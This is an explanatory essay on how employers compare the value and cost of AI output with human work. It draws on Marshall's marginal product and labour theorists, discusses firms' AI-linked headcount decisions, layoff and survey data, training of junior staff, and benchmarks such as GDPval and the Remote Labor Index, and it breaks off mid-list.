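# People as headcount: how valuing AI output against human work affects the demand for labour

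## What a worker's output is worth, and to whom

Headcount is the number of people an organisation employs. Managers use it to measure both cost, since each employee draws a salary, and capacity, since each can do a certain amount of work in a month. People who plan this way describe a worker by output, such as the number of reports or insurance claims completed for a given salary. This leads them, sooner or later, to ask whether they could get the same output more cheaply elsewhere. AI systems that write, program and analyse have made this a practical question for office work.

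Long before computers, economists compared human work with the output of machines such as steam ploughs and spinning machines. They asked what happens to the demand for a worker when a machine matches what that worker produces. The demand sometimes disappears, but not always. "What the worker is worth" can refer to at least four different sums of money, and a machine does not change them all at once.

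### Why employers want workers at all

*Labour demand* is how much work employers want to buy at each wage. Hardly any of them want the work for its own sake. Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that people want a flour mill only because it helps to make bread, which they do want. Economists call this derived demand. In Marshall's longer example, a builder will pay plasterers at most the price of the house minus the cost of everything else that goes into it. If a house sells for $300,000 and everything except the plastering costs $290,000, the builder will pay no more than $10,000 for the plastering, however good it is.

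So plasterers can lose work without getting any worse at plastering, because fewer people want houses. They can also be paid surprisingly well, because plastering is a small part of the cost of a house. Marshall reckoned that even a 50 per cent rise in their pay would add very little to the total and put off few buyers. Their pay is still limited, because a buyer can settle for less plaster, or a builder can find someone outside the trade who does the job tolerably well.

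A technology is a *substitute* for a kind of work if it lowers the demand for that work, and a *complement* if it raises it. The same machine can be a substitute for one kind of work and a complement to another. A bricklaying machine might well be a substitute for bricklayers. If it also made houses cheaper, so that builders put up more of them, it would be a complement to plasterers, because every extra house needs plaster.

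### The last worker hired

A builder who knows that people want houses still has to decide how many plasterers to hire. Employers make such decisions by looking at the *marginal product*, which is the extra output, or its money value, that one more worker adds. Marshall wrote that a careful businessman constantly asks "whether he has the right number of men for his work". One of Marshall's examples is a railway manager who wonders whether a second guard on a busy train would save enough time and annoyance to be worth the extra pay.

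His worked example is a sheep farm. All the shepherds are equally able, and a year's wage equals the price of 20 sheep.

| Shepherds | Sheep sold in a year | Added by the last shepherd | Sheep left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 580 | – | 420 |
| 9 | 615 | 35 | 435 |
| 10 | 640 | 25 | 440 |
| 11 | 660 | 20 | 440 |
| 12 | 676 | 16 | 436 |

The farmer gains by hiring the ninth and tenth shepherds, breaks even on the eleventh and loses on the twelfth. If the wage were 25 sheep, it would be doubtful whether the tenth was worth hiring.

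With eleven shepherds, the farm sells 60 sheep per shepherd and pays each a wage worth 20. The difference has to cover rent, general expenses and the farmer's profit, so it does not prove that the shepherds are underpaid. The wage reflects what the farm would lose by going from eleven shepherds to ten, but understates what it would lose by letting several go. On Marshall's figures, dismissing three of the eleven would save wages worth 60 sheep but reduce sales by 80. For the same reason, a manager who values a whole department at the sum of its salaries underestimates what the firm would lose without it.

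Marshall warned that marginal product depends on more than the worker. A shepherd who adds 20 sheep on a well-run farm might add only 15 under a bad manager. Marshall also denied that the doctrine amounts to a theory of wages, because working out what the eleventh shepherd adds requires already knowing the farm's other costs, and the answer changes with the demand for mutton and the number of shepherds available. He compared the highest wage a farmer will pay to the safety valve on a boiler, whose movements show the pressure but don't cause it.

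### Four sums of money in one report

Suppose an office worker earns $6,000 a month and writes 40 reports. If labour is the only cost, each report costs $6,000 ÷ 40 = $150 to produce. If other firms can hire similar writers at the same pay, competition will hold the price at $150, because a firm that charges more loses its customers to a rival and a firm that charges less cannot cover the salary. Some buyers would have paid $400, perhaps because the report keeps them out of a bad contract.

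That gives four sums:

- What the report is worth to its buyer. For the keenest buyers this is $400. For everyone who buys, it is at least $150.
- The market price, $150.
- The worker's wage, $6,000 a month, which comes to $150 a report.
- The *replacement cost*, meaning what it would cost to get the same work done another way. Before any machine exists, the other way is a second writer on the same salary, so this is also $150.

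Three of the four amounts are equal, which is probably why people who think in headcount treat them as one. Nobody records the $400 in their accounts.

Marshall called the gap between what a buyer would have paid and what the buyer does pay "consumer's surplus", and he used tea to show how to measure it. His tea drinker would pay 20 shillings for a first pound in the year, 14 for a second, and so on down to 2 shillings for a seventh. At a price of 2 shillings he buys all seven, paying 14 shillings for tea worth at least 59 shillings to him, a surplus of 45. We can infer the value of the seventh pound from the price, but almost nothing about the value of the first. Similarly, the buyer who would have paid $400 for a report but paid $150 has a surplus of $250, which no one could work out from the invoice alone.

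### What a machine changes first

Suppose an AI system can now produce a report that buyers accept as equal to the worker's. It costs $50, including computing and the time someone spends checking it. The replacement cost drops immediately, while the other sums change later or not at all.

| Per report | Before the machine | When the machine arrives | After rivals adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the keenest buyer | $400 | $400 | $400 |
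| Market price | $150 | $150 | $50 |
| Wage cost, at the old salary | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Replacement cost | $150 | $50 | $50 |

In the middle column, a firm that is the only one with the machine can still charge $150 and keep the extra $100. Once its rivals have the machine too, competition lowers the price to $50, and the surplus of the buyer willing to pay most rises from $250 to $350, even though the report is exactly as useful as before.

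The worker's marginal product is still 40 reports a month, but those reports now sell for 40 × $50 = $2,000, against a salary of $6,000. The machine's cost now caps what anyone will pay a person for an identical report. The employer can cut the salary, move the worker to other work that earns $6,000, or end the job. Some people who would not pay $150 for a report will pay $50, and the amount of work left in the trade partly depends on how many of them there are.

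In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx gave the example of a steam plough that did in an hour, for threepence, what 66 men did for 15 shillings. He argued that the 15 shillings measured only the men's wages. On his assumptions, they added 30 shillings of value in that hour, and the employer kept the other half. But an employer deciding whether to buy the machine compares its cost only with the wages it would save. This rule doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, and it implies, oddly, that badly paid people are safer from machines. Marx reported that the English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because the labourers who broke stone in England earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

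The comparison so far counts only the reports a worker produces. Most jobs consist of several activities, or *tasks*, and a machine can take over one while the rest of the job remains. The report writer presumably also talks to clients, decides what is worth investigating and answers for the conclusions, none of which is included in the figure of 40 a month.

Automation's effect on pay and employment can depend greatly on which tasks it takes over, not just how many. Alex Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* summarises two contrasting examples from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialised, so pay rose and fewer people qualified for it. In warehouses, inventory systems took over the harder tasks, which opened the job to more people, so employment grew and pay fell.

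### Labour as an interchangeable input

The habit of seeing workers as interchangeable units is older than AI, and some of the sharpest accounts of it come from its critics. Marx distinguished the worker from what the worker sells, which is *labour-power*, a person's mental and physical capacity to work. The worker sells it for a limited time, because someone who sold it once and for all would be a slave. Marx thought its value, like that of any other commodity, depended on what it takes to produce it. For labour-power, that means the worker's food, housing and training, and the upkeep of the children who will eventually replace the worker. He allowed that custom and history help decide what counts as a necessity. In a footnote he quoted Thomas Hobbes, for whom a man's worth was his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power".

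Marshall wrote that if people were brought into the world and trained on the same principles as a horse or a machine, their pay would roughly cover the cost of producing them. Because they are not, economists have to explain who gets the large surplus that modern production yields above bare necessities.

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, attacked the idea of labour as a commodity. In "The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities", a chapter of *The Great Transformation* (1944), he defined a commodity as something that people produce for sale. Labour doesn't fit this definition because it is human activity, nobody has children in order to stock the labour market, and no one can store the activity or detach it from the rest of a life. A broader definition, covering anything that people buy and sell, would include labour, and Polanyi himself granted that its supply and demand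 are real. His practical point holds under either definition. A firm can switch off a machine without harming it, but leaving someone's labour-power unused affects the person who carries it. That harm falls largely outside the firm, so it does not enter the comparison between $150 and $50.

Human capital theory rejects a different assumption, that workers' abilities are fixed. Gary Becker recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), that economists generally assumed this until the 1950s. In his approach, people decide on schooling and training by weighing the benefits, including cultural ones, against the costs, mainly the time they give up. Critics at the time found the term "human capital" demeaning because it seemed to treat people as machines, and Becker hesitated for a long while before using it as a book title. Yet the theory gives workers a larger role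 than the headcount view does, because it treats them as investors with something to lose. A writer who spent years learning to produce a $150 report takes a loss when the price falls to $50, even though the writer is as skilled as before.

Becker also distinguished general knowledge, which is useful in many firms, from knowledge that is useful in only one, such as who in the company is good at what. He observed that workers with a lot of firm-specific knowledge are the last to lose their jobs in a downturn. Replacing them costs more than their salary suggests, because a new hire, and perhaps an AI system, would need time to learn the same things.

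Imas traces the modern interchangeable worker to the factory, which broke craft into standard steps and so separated the product from its maker. People who buy a phone don't know or care who assembled it. He thinks most people see AI as the last stage of that process, in which a machine that can write the brief or read the scan replaces the human. He argues that a machine's ability to do the work doesn't mean the human will be replaced, because as people grow richer, they spend more on things they value partly for the person behind them.

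The same picture fits into a single line of algebra. Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), writes the output of an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do, as

Y = A F(K, L + M)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour, M is machines that can do whatever people do, and F is the way the inputs combine. The plus sign between L and M expresses the headcount view that a unit of one is as good as a unit of the other. Under this assumption, wages fall as machines accumulate. Korinek also models economies in which some tasks always remain for people. There, new capital that complements those tasks raises wages while automation lowers them, and either effect can be larger. In the report writer's case, the machine's report can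 be counted as equal to the writer's because the example assumes that buyers accept it as equal. The same is true of the whole job only if the machine can also do the tasks that the count of 40 reports leaves out, and if the clients do not mind who does them.

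## How employers use headcount when they decide about AI

Large employers plan their staffing in posts. A department head gets permission to employ ten report writers, for example, and the finance department turns that into a budget. At $6,000 a month each, ten of the writers described above cost $60,000 a month and produce 400 reports. Then someone, perhaps a software vendor or the chief executive, claims that AI can produce an acceptable report for $50. The budget lists writers rather than reports, so the manager has to convert the price per report into a price per post. One writer produces 40 reports a month, so the same output from AI would cost $2,000.

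The manager can now freeze hiring, cut posts, or keep everyone and produce more.

| Decision | Writers | Reports a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 400 | $60,000 |
| Don't replace a writer who leaves | 9 | 400 | $56,000 |
| Cut five posts | 5 | 400 | $40,000 |
| Keep everyone and add 400 AI reports | 10 | 800 | $80,000 |

A freeze saves the least at first, but it needs no severance pay and no announcement. The cut saves $20,000 a month. Expansion costs more than doing nothing, and it pays only if the firm can sell another 400 reports for more than $50 each. The manager can see the saving from a cut in the budget, whereas the extra sales are a forecast that somebody has to defend. But the $50 includes the time a person spends checking, and a manager who closes posts through a freeze or a cut may lose the people who do that checking.

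In *The Pinhole View of AI Value*, the software engineer Kent Beck complains about this bias in response to an investor who advised firms to replace $1 million of salaries with a $100,000 AI service. Beck points out that if ten support staff can now handle the enquiries that used to need 25, the firm could keep all 25 and serve far more customers. A growing firm could also put off two hires for six months and save their salaries in the meantime. Beck thinks the replacement story persuades people because anyone can do the subtraction. OpenAI also argues for expansion, saying that a business can now fix a process that once took too much specialist time. It has an obvious interest in that answer because it sells the AI that would do the extra work.

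### Revenue per employee

Investors often compare firms by revenue per employee, which is annual revenue divided by the number of employees. This is an average, and averages are a poor guide to hiring. Marshall's farm sells 72.5 sheep per shepherd with eight shepherds and 60 with eleven, so a farmer who went by that ratio would stop at eight and end the year 20 sheep poorer than with eleven.

Cutting staff raises revenue per employee whenever the firm's revenue falls by a smaller percentage than its headcount. A company that dismisses 20 per cent of its staff and loses 10 per cent of its revenue raises its revenue per employee by 12.5 per cent, even if its profit falls. Revenue can also fall later than headcount, because employees leave the count within weeks while customers on annual contracts take longer to leave. The firm can also pay a contractor or an AI supplier without adding to its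 headcount.

Revenue per employee has risen steeply at technology firms. Richard Waters (2026), in a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, puts it at $1.5 million to $2.5 million at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, up from roughly $1 million to $1.5 million at the height of the pandemic. Microsoft employs about as many people as it did four years ago, but its revenue is two-thirds higher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees and revenue of about $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

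Anthropic sells AI during an AI boom, so its revenue would probably have soared however its own staff worked. Its figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the output of a worker equipped with AI. Waters adds that the company may still have to hire heavily, since competing with the technology giants takes a large sales and support force. About 60 per cent of Microsoft's employees work in sales, marketing and operations.

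Some managers prefer a measure that dismissing staff cannot improve. In *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026), Heather Zorn, a vice-president at Amazon, calls revenue growth "the ultimate KPI" (key performance indicator).

### What firms have said and done

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that any team asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. Managers already have to show that there is enough work for another person, and this added requirement is hard to meet because nobody can try every way of using AI. The rule keeps vacancies from opening without dismissing anyone. Shopify still recruited junior staff, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, spoke that year of hiring about 1,000 interns.

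Klarna, a Swedish payments company, measured its AI's work in jobs. In February 2024 it announced that its customer-service assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it put the assistant's work at more than 850 agents, although people often cite the case as a failure of AI. The mistake was to assume that handling two-thirds of the conversations meant providing two-thirds of the service.

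Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, made a much deeper cut. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, laid off about 4,000 people, which Rogelberg puts at 40 per cent of the staff. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that by August Dorsey was telling investors that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before, and that other businesses could do the same. Dorsey was judging his own decision, and faster releases do not necessarily earn more money. In December the Spanish news site Qué! (2026) reported in *Jack Dorsey despidos* that Dorsey had given a further explanation, that a long chain of command had slowed the flow of information and Block needed fewer managers. A firm could cut managers for that reason without using AI.

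In January 2026 Bob Sternfels, the head of the consultancy McKinsey, gave the firm's size as 60,000, counting 40,000 people and 20,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). At the conference Rogelberg covered, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said she expects agents to appear on company organisation charts too. Adding people and agents together makes little sense, because 20,000 agents could represent almost any amount of work. An employee works roughly 40 hours a week, but a firm can copy an agent in seconds or leave it idle for a month.

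### AI bills beside salaries

The cost of an agent is more informative than the number of agents, and at the AI companies it has grown to the size of a salary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026. The figure was $14 in late March, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and more than $600 by mid-August, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

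The median AI bill of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which is more than some researchers cost and less than others. The research group Epoch AI estimates that annual pay in the field ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a star researcher. The AI bill would therefore pay a dozen postdocs for a year, or a star researcher for about a week.

The dollar figures value the AI at list prices, but OpenAI pays only for the computing, which presumably costs less. If it could have sold the same computing to customers, though, the list price is roughly what it gives up. Anthropic's filings contain a similar comparison for a whole company. Waters reports that earlier in 2026 the list-price value of the AI that Anthropic used internally overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

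OpenAI pays for AI on top of its researchers' salaries, so this spending is not a replacement cost. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI also counts 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, but this measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run all day without finishing anything useful. A firm that spends more on AI for each researcher it keeps is treating AI as a complement to researchers, at least for now.

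AI that complements human work can still lead to job losses, even among employees whose work AI cannot do, because employers have to find the money to pay for the AI. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Waters writes that data centres have pushed up technology companies' depreciation and running costs, giving managers another reason to hold down payroll.

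### Announced cuts and what executives report

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21 per cent of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was up 160 per cent on the same months of 2025. Cuts for all reasons fell 41 per cent from a year earlier, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

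The monthly figures vary too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Announcements by a few large companies probably explain most of the variation. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and insurers announced more cuts than in any other month on record.

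Executives mostly report that AI has had little effect on their own firms. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper in which more than 90 per cent of executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89 per cent saw none on labour productivity. A separate March 2026 NBER survey of about 750 executives also found little effect on employment.

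These two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so 142,393 cuts are less than a tenth of one per cent of them. If a small number of big firms made most of those cuts, nine executives in ten could truthfully report no change. Counts of announced layoffs can overstate job losses, because some planned cuts never happen. They can also understate them because, as Lichtenberg notes, they miss hiring freezes, vacancies that nobody posts and teams that shrink as people leave. Shopify's rule, for example, would add nothing to Challenger's total. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated the net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

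These survey results also describe the past. The executives behind the 90 per cent figure expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent on average over the following three years. That reduction is small, but some employers will act on such an expectation before it comes true.

### Cuts made early, and AI as a pretext

"We cut these jobs because of AI" can describe at least four situations, and an outsider can sometimes tell them apart.

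| Why the posts went | What to look for beforehand | What to look for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Staff use it for those tasks, and the firm can give volumes and error rates | Output and quality hold up with fewer people |
| The firm expects AI to do the work | The system is still on trial, or the target date is years away | Backlogs or rehiring if the forecast was wrong |
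| AI is a pretext | Falling sales or earlier overhiring, and nobody can name the tasks | AI use stays low and the posts stay closed |
| AI took the budget | AI spending rises faster than revenue | Remaining staff take over the tasks, or the firm drops them |

Procter & Gamble seems to have made its plan for 2030 in anticipation of automation. Because the target is gradual, the company can revise it if the automation disappoints. Klarna's return to human agents is the sort of correction a firm makes when it has moved too far ahead of what its system can do, although Klarna's system did handle the volume of work claimed for it.

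Pretexts are harder to prove because outsiders don't know the firm's motives. The best clue is probably whether the employer can describe the work that has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes this point, and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, who does not see AI replacing workers en masse in the data. Past hiring is another clue. Waters describes how large technology companies hired in line with their revenue during the pandemic and have restrained headcount since. A technology firm that attributes layoffs to AI in 2026 may be finishing a correction that began before its AI tools worked well.

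Some statements don't fit any row neatly. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024), an online list updated since 2024, includes the software company monday.com, which cut about 620 jobs, 20 per cent of its workforce. Its management denied that it meant to replace people directly with AI or to save money, and said that AI was changing how software companies have to operate. It is hard to think of evidence that would contradict an explanation that broad. Uber was more specific, naming AI as one of three reasons for cutting 10 per cent of the jobs in its customer-service department.

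A company might prefer to blame layoffs on AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, but the tactic doesn't seem to work very well. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh whose article Tangermann quotes, looked at share prices after layoff announcements tied to AI and found an average return close to zero. Companies also have a reason to hide AI's role, because few want a reputation for replacing people with machines. Challenger's count could therefore be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

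### What workers expect

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers to estimate the probability of losing their job to generative AI in the next two years, and the average answer was 20 per cent. They put this question to all workers only in the last wave. In earlier waves they either left it out or asked only those who used AI at work, so the survey cannot show whether the general level of fear has been rising.

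For comparison, in a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next twelve months at 13 per cent. The 20 per cent average covers twice as long a period, but it is still high for a single cause. A worried minority raises that average. Among workers who do not use AI in their jobs, 53 per cent put the risk below 5 per cent.

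People who use AI at work are more afraid of it. Their average risk estimate is 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for those who don't use it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, each extra ten hours of use a week is associated with a risk estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers with above-median fear more often use AI for programming, mathematics or technology design, while less worried workers more often use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do a central part of their job. That is plausible, but the survey cannot rule out that people who already feel threatened practise using AI more.

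The same paper finds no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations where it is most useful, and concludes that the fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because workers who answered in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. The data do show that they feared far more layoffs than had happened so far. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may cut spending or look for other work, so the expectation can have effects even if it turns out to be wrong.

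### The junior who costs more than the machine

Comparing a worker's present output with AI's is especially misleading at the start of a career. Suppose a trainee earns $4,000 a month and produces work that AI would produce for $1,500. On the headcount view, the firm loses $2,500 a month, or $90,000 over three years of training. If the trainee then becomes an expert worth $3,000 a month more than their salary, the firm recovers the $90,000 after another 30 months and gains from then on. The comparison with AI leaves out everything after the training period, which is why the firm hired a trainee.

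Before AI, the firm hardly needed to think about the cost of training. If a trainee's work was worth about $4,000 a month, it covered nearly all of that cost. In this example, AI has removed the routine work that used to pay for the training, though the future expert is no less valuable.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model apprenticeship in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Novices in the model have no money to buy training from an expert, so they do simple tasks for less than the tasks are worth while the expert gradually passes on knowledge. AI lowers the value of what novices can offer because it can do the simple tasks. It also makes trained experts more productive, which raises the value of the training, so novices will accept harder terms to finish it. Apprenticeship survives if the second effect is strong enough to make up for the first.

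The danger to trainee jobs is greatest where AI can do a beginner's work but adds little to an expert's. A trainee can accept lower pay, but only down to the legal minimum or the cost of living near the office.

Even a firm that sees the long-term value may refuse to pay for it, because the expert can leave. If the person in the example resigns a year after qualifying, the firm has recovered $36,000 of its $90,000, and a competitor gets the rest of the benefit. Becker distinguished firm-specific knowledge, which a firm can safely pay for because it is useless elsewhere, from general skills, which workers take with them when they leave. Each firm would rather hire experts that someone else has trained, but if they all do this, there will eventually be too few experts to hire.

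In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide estimates how automating entry-level work could affect economic growth. In Ide's model, young workers pick up skills by working alongside experienced ones. Automating entry-level tasks raises output at once, but the next generation learns less and has less to teach the one after it. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, depending on how much entry-level work AI takes over. At the upper end, output after 30 years would be about 10 per cent lower than it otherwise would have been. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that people learn mainly by doing the tasks that AI takes over.

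There are decent reasons to think firms will adapt. If experts become scarce, their pay will rise, and young people will accept worse terms to become experts. Firms can write contracts that reward staying or that ask leavers to repay part of the cost of training. Training may also get cheaper. Beck expects new employees who learn with AI to become productive sooner and to take up less of their senior colleagues' time. A trainee who needs eighteen months instead of three years costs the firm in the example $45,000 instead of $90,000. Ide finds that AI assistants which share expert knowledge can make up for part of the loss, though they may also lead young workers to skip the practice that would have made them experts.

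Most of these adjustments take time. A firm that stops hiring trainees saves money this year but runs short of experts perhaps ten years later, when it has a different chief executive. Economists have already found falling employment among young workers in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, though they disagree about the cause.

A more radical reply is that the experts may not be needed. The $3,000 a month in the example depends on AI still being unable to do the expert's work by the time the trainee has learned it. If AI improves quickly enough, the training will be a waste for both employer and trainee. An employer deciding whether to hire a trainee in 2026 is therefore betting, either way, on what AI will be able to do in the 2030s, since a firm without trainees will need either better AI or experts trained by other firms.

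## How AI output is priced against human work

The earlier example, in which a $50 AI report replaces one that costs $150, depends on buyers accepting the two as equal. An employer who wants to price AI work has to find out how often they do. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to measure this, usually by giving AI systems work that professionals have already done and asking people who know the trade to compare the results.

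### Experts compare the deliverables

OpenAI's test GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations whose workers earn the most in total and whose tasks are at least 60 per cent digital.

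Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work. Each task has a request, often with files, and the finished product, or deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker uses a price list to prepare a quote for a client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

To score a model on GDPval, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank unlabelled deliverables, one by the professional and the rest by AI. Each comparison takes them over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. In 2025 the best model on the 220 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 84.9 per cent, so the graders preferred the professional's work in about 15 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's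 launch page for the later *GPT-6 Astra* lists no GDPval score.

Rankings are an imperfect guide for employers, because work can lose a comparison and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts rated about 29 per cent of them bad or catastrophic and another 23 per cent better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. If acceptable work is counted, around 80 per cent of GPT-5's work was usable, about twice its win rate of 39 per cent. Appearance also affects the ranking. Claude did well partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

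GDPval is easily confused with GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, point out that GDPval-AA contains no human work. An AI judge compares one model's deliverable with another's, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 56 per cent of their comparisons. The gap would be the same whether both models were far better than a human accountant or far worse.

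### Freelance projects with a real price

GDPval estimates what its tasks are worth by multiplying hours by a typical wage, but freelance work already has a price. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, and the hours and price they reported. The average project took 29 hours and the median 11.5.

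Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. This measure is stricter than GDPval's because the AI has to finish a whole commission, and many commissions involve 3D models or animation, which AI systems handle less well than text.

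In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists July 2026 pass rates of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, had earlier reported 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted its run. If it had failed the remaining 22, its pass rate would have been 14.6 per cent.

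Better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had an hour per project and few relevant programs. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. The 2.5 per cent therefore probably understated what AI could do in 2025, though employers don't much care whether an improvement comes from the model or the tools around it. Fable 5 still led the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in late July. Anthropic has since released newer models, so 15.8 per cent is probably out of date.

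Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", the total the freelancers charged for the projects an agent completed. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, worth $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the $143,991 for the whole set. The projects it completed were therefore cheaper than average, as were those completed by every other agent in the 2025 test. This could easily be chance, because the agents completed so few projects and a handful of projects in the set were very expensive.

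The other measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of the whole set when the client uses the cheapest method that works for each project:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) ÷ (sum of the human costs)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $400 and $1,400 from freelancers, and an AI system completes the first for $20 but fails on the others. The total cost falls from $2,000 to $1,820, or by 9 per cent. Scale AI's leaderboard defines a similar measure, "cost savings", as the average percentage saved per project. Here it would be 30 per cent, because each project counts equally regardless of its price.

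Both measures overstate the value of AI output because they leave out the cost of failed attempts and of checking, and they assume that the client knows in advance which projects the AI can do. The July 2026 announcement gives no figure for autoflation or dollars earned.

### Estimating time saved in every occupation

The two tests above are expensive and cover a small part of the economy. To cover all of it, economists usually estimate *exposure*, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. One way is to have people or a language model rate task descriptions against a set of criteria, without testing whether AI can do the work. Another is to count the tasks people already use AI for, but this misses tasks nobody has tried, and Anthropic's published data on the use of Claude covers only 17 per cent of tasks.

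Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, use simulation to estimate how much time a chatbot would save workers. Their project, EconEvals, starts from a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. For each task, a language model simulates a worker using a chatbot. It lists the steps and estimates how long each would take without help and how much of that time the chatbot would save. If a task takes 100 minutes and the chatbot saves 40 minutes of drafting and 15 of looking things up, the saving is 55 per cent. Readers can trace the total back to the estimates for each step.

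In one simulation, current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 per cent of occupations. But people make little use of Claude on 79 per cent of the tasks with large predicted savings. Perhaps workers have been slow to notice what AI can do, or can't use it because of privacy rules and proprietary software. The simulation may also overestimate the savings, because a language model estimates both how long a task takes and how much time AI would save, and nobody has checked most of those estimates against measured times.

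EconEvals also includes a set of test questions that cost under $1,000 to produce, while the researchers estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000. Results on the EconEvals questions predict GDPval scores by occupation better than general AI tests do, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better in quality and closer to what workers hand in. EconEvals seems most useful for choosing which kinds of work to examine, and the comparisons with professionals seem most useful for measuring how well AI does that work.

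Saving a worker's time also doesn't immediately save the employer money. A report writer who finishes two hours early still costs $6,000 a month, so the employer gains financially only by finding a use for the two hours or hiring fewer writers.

### The cost of trying AI first

A success rate becomes a price once the employer decides what to do with the failures. Suppose the firm tries AI on every task. A person checks the result, and if it isn't good enough, someone does the work from scratch at the usual price. Four numbers determine the average cost:

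- M, the cost of running the AI
- R, the cost of checking its work
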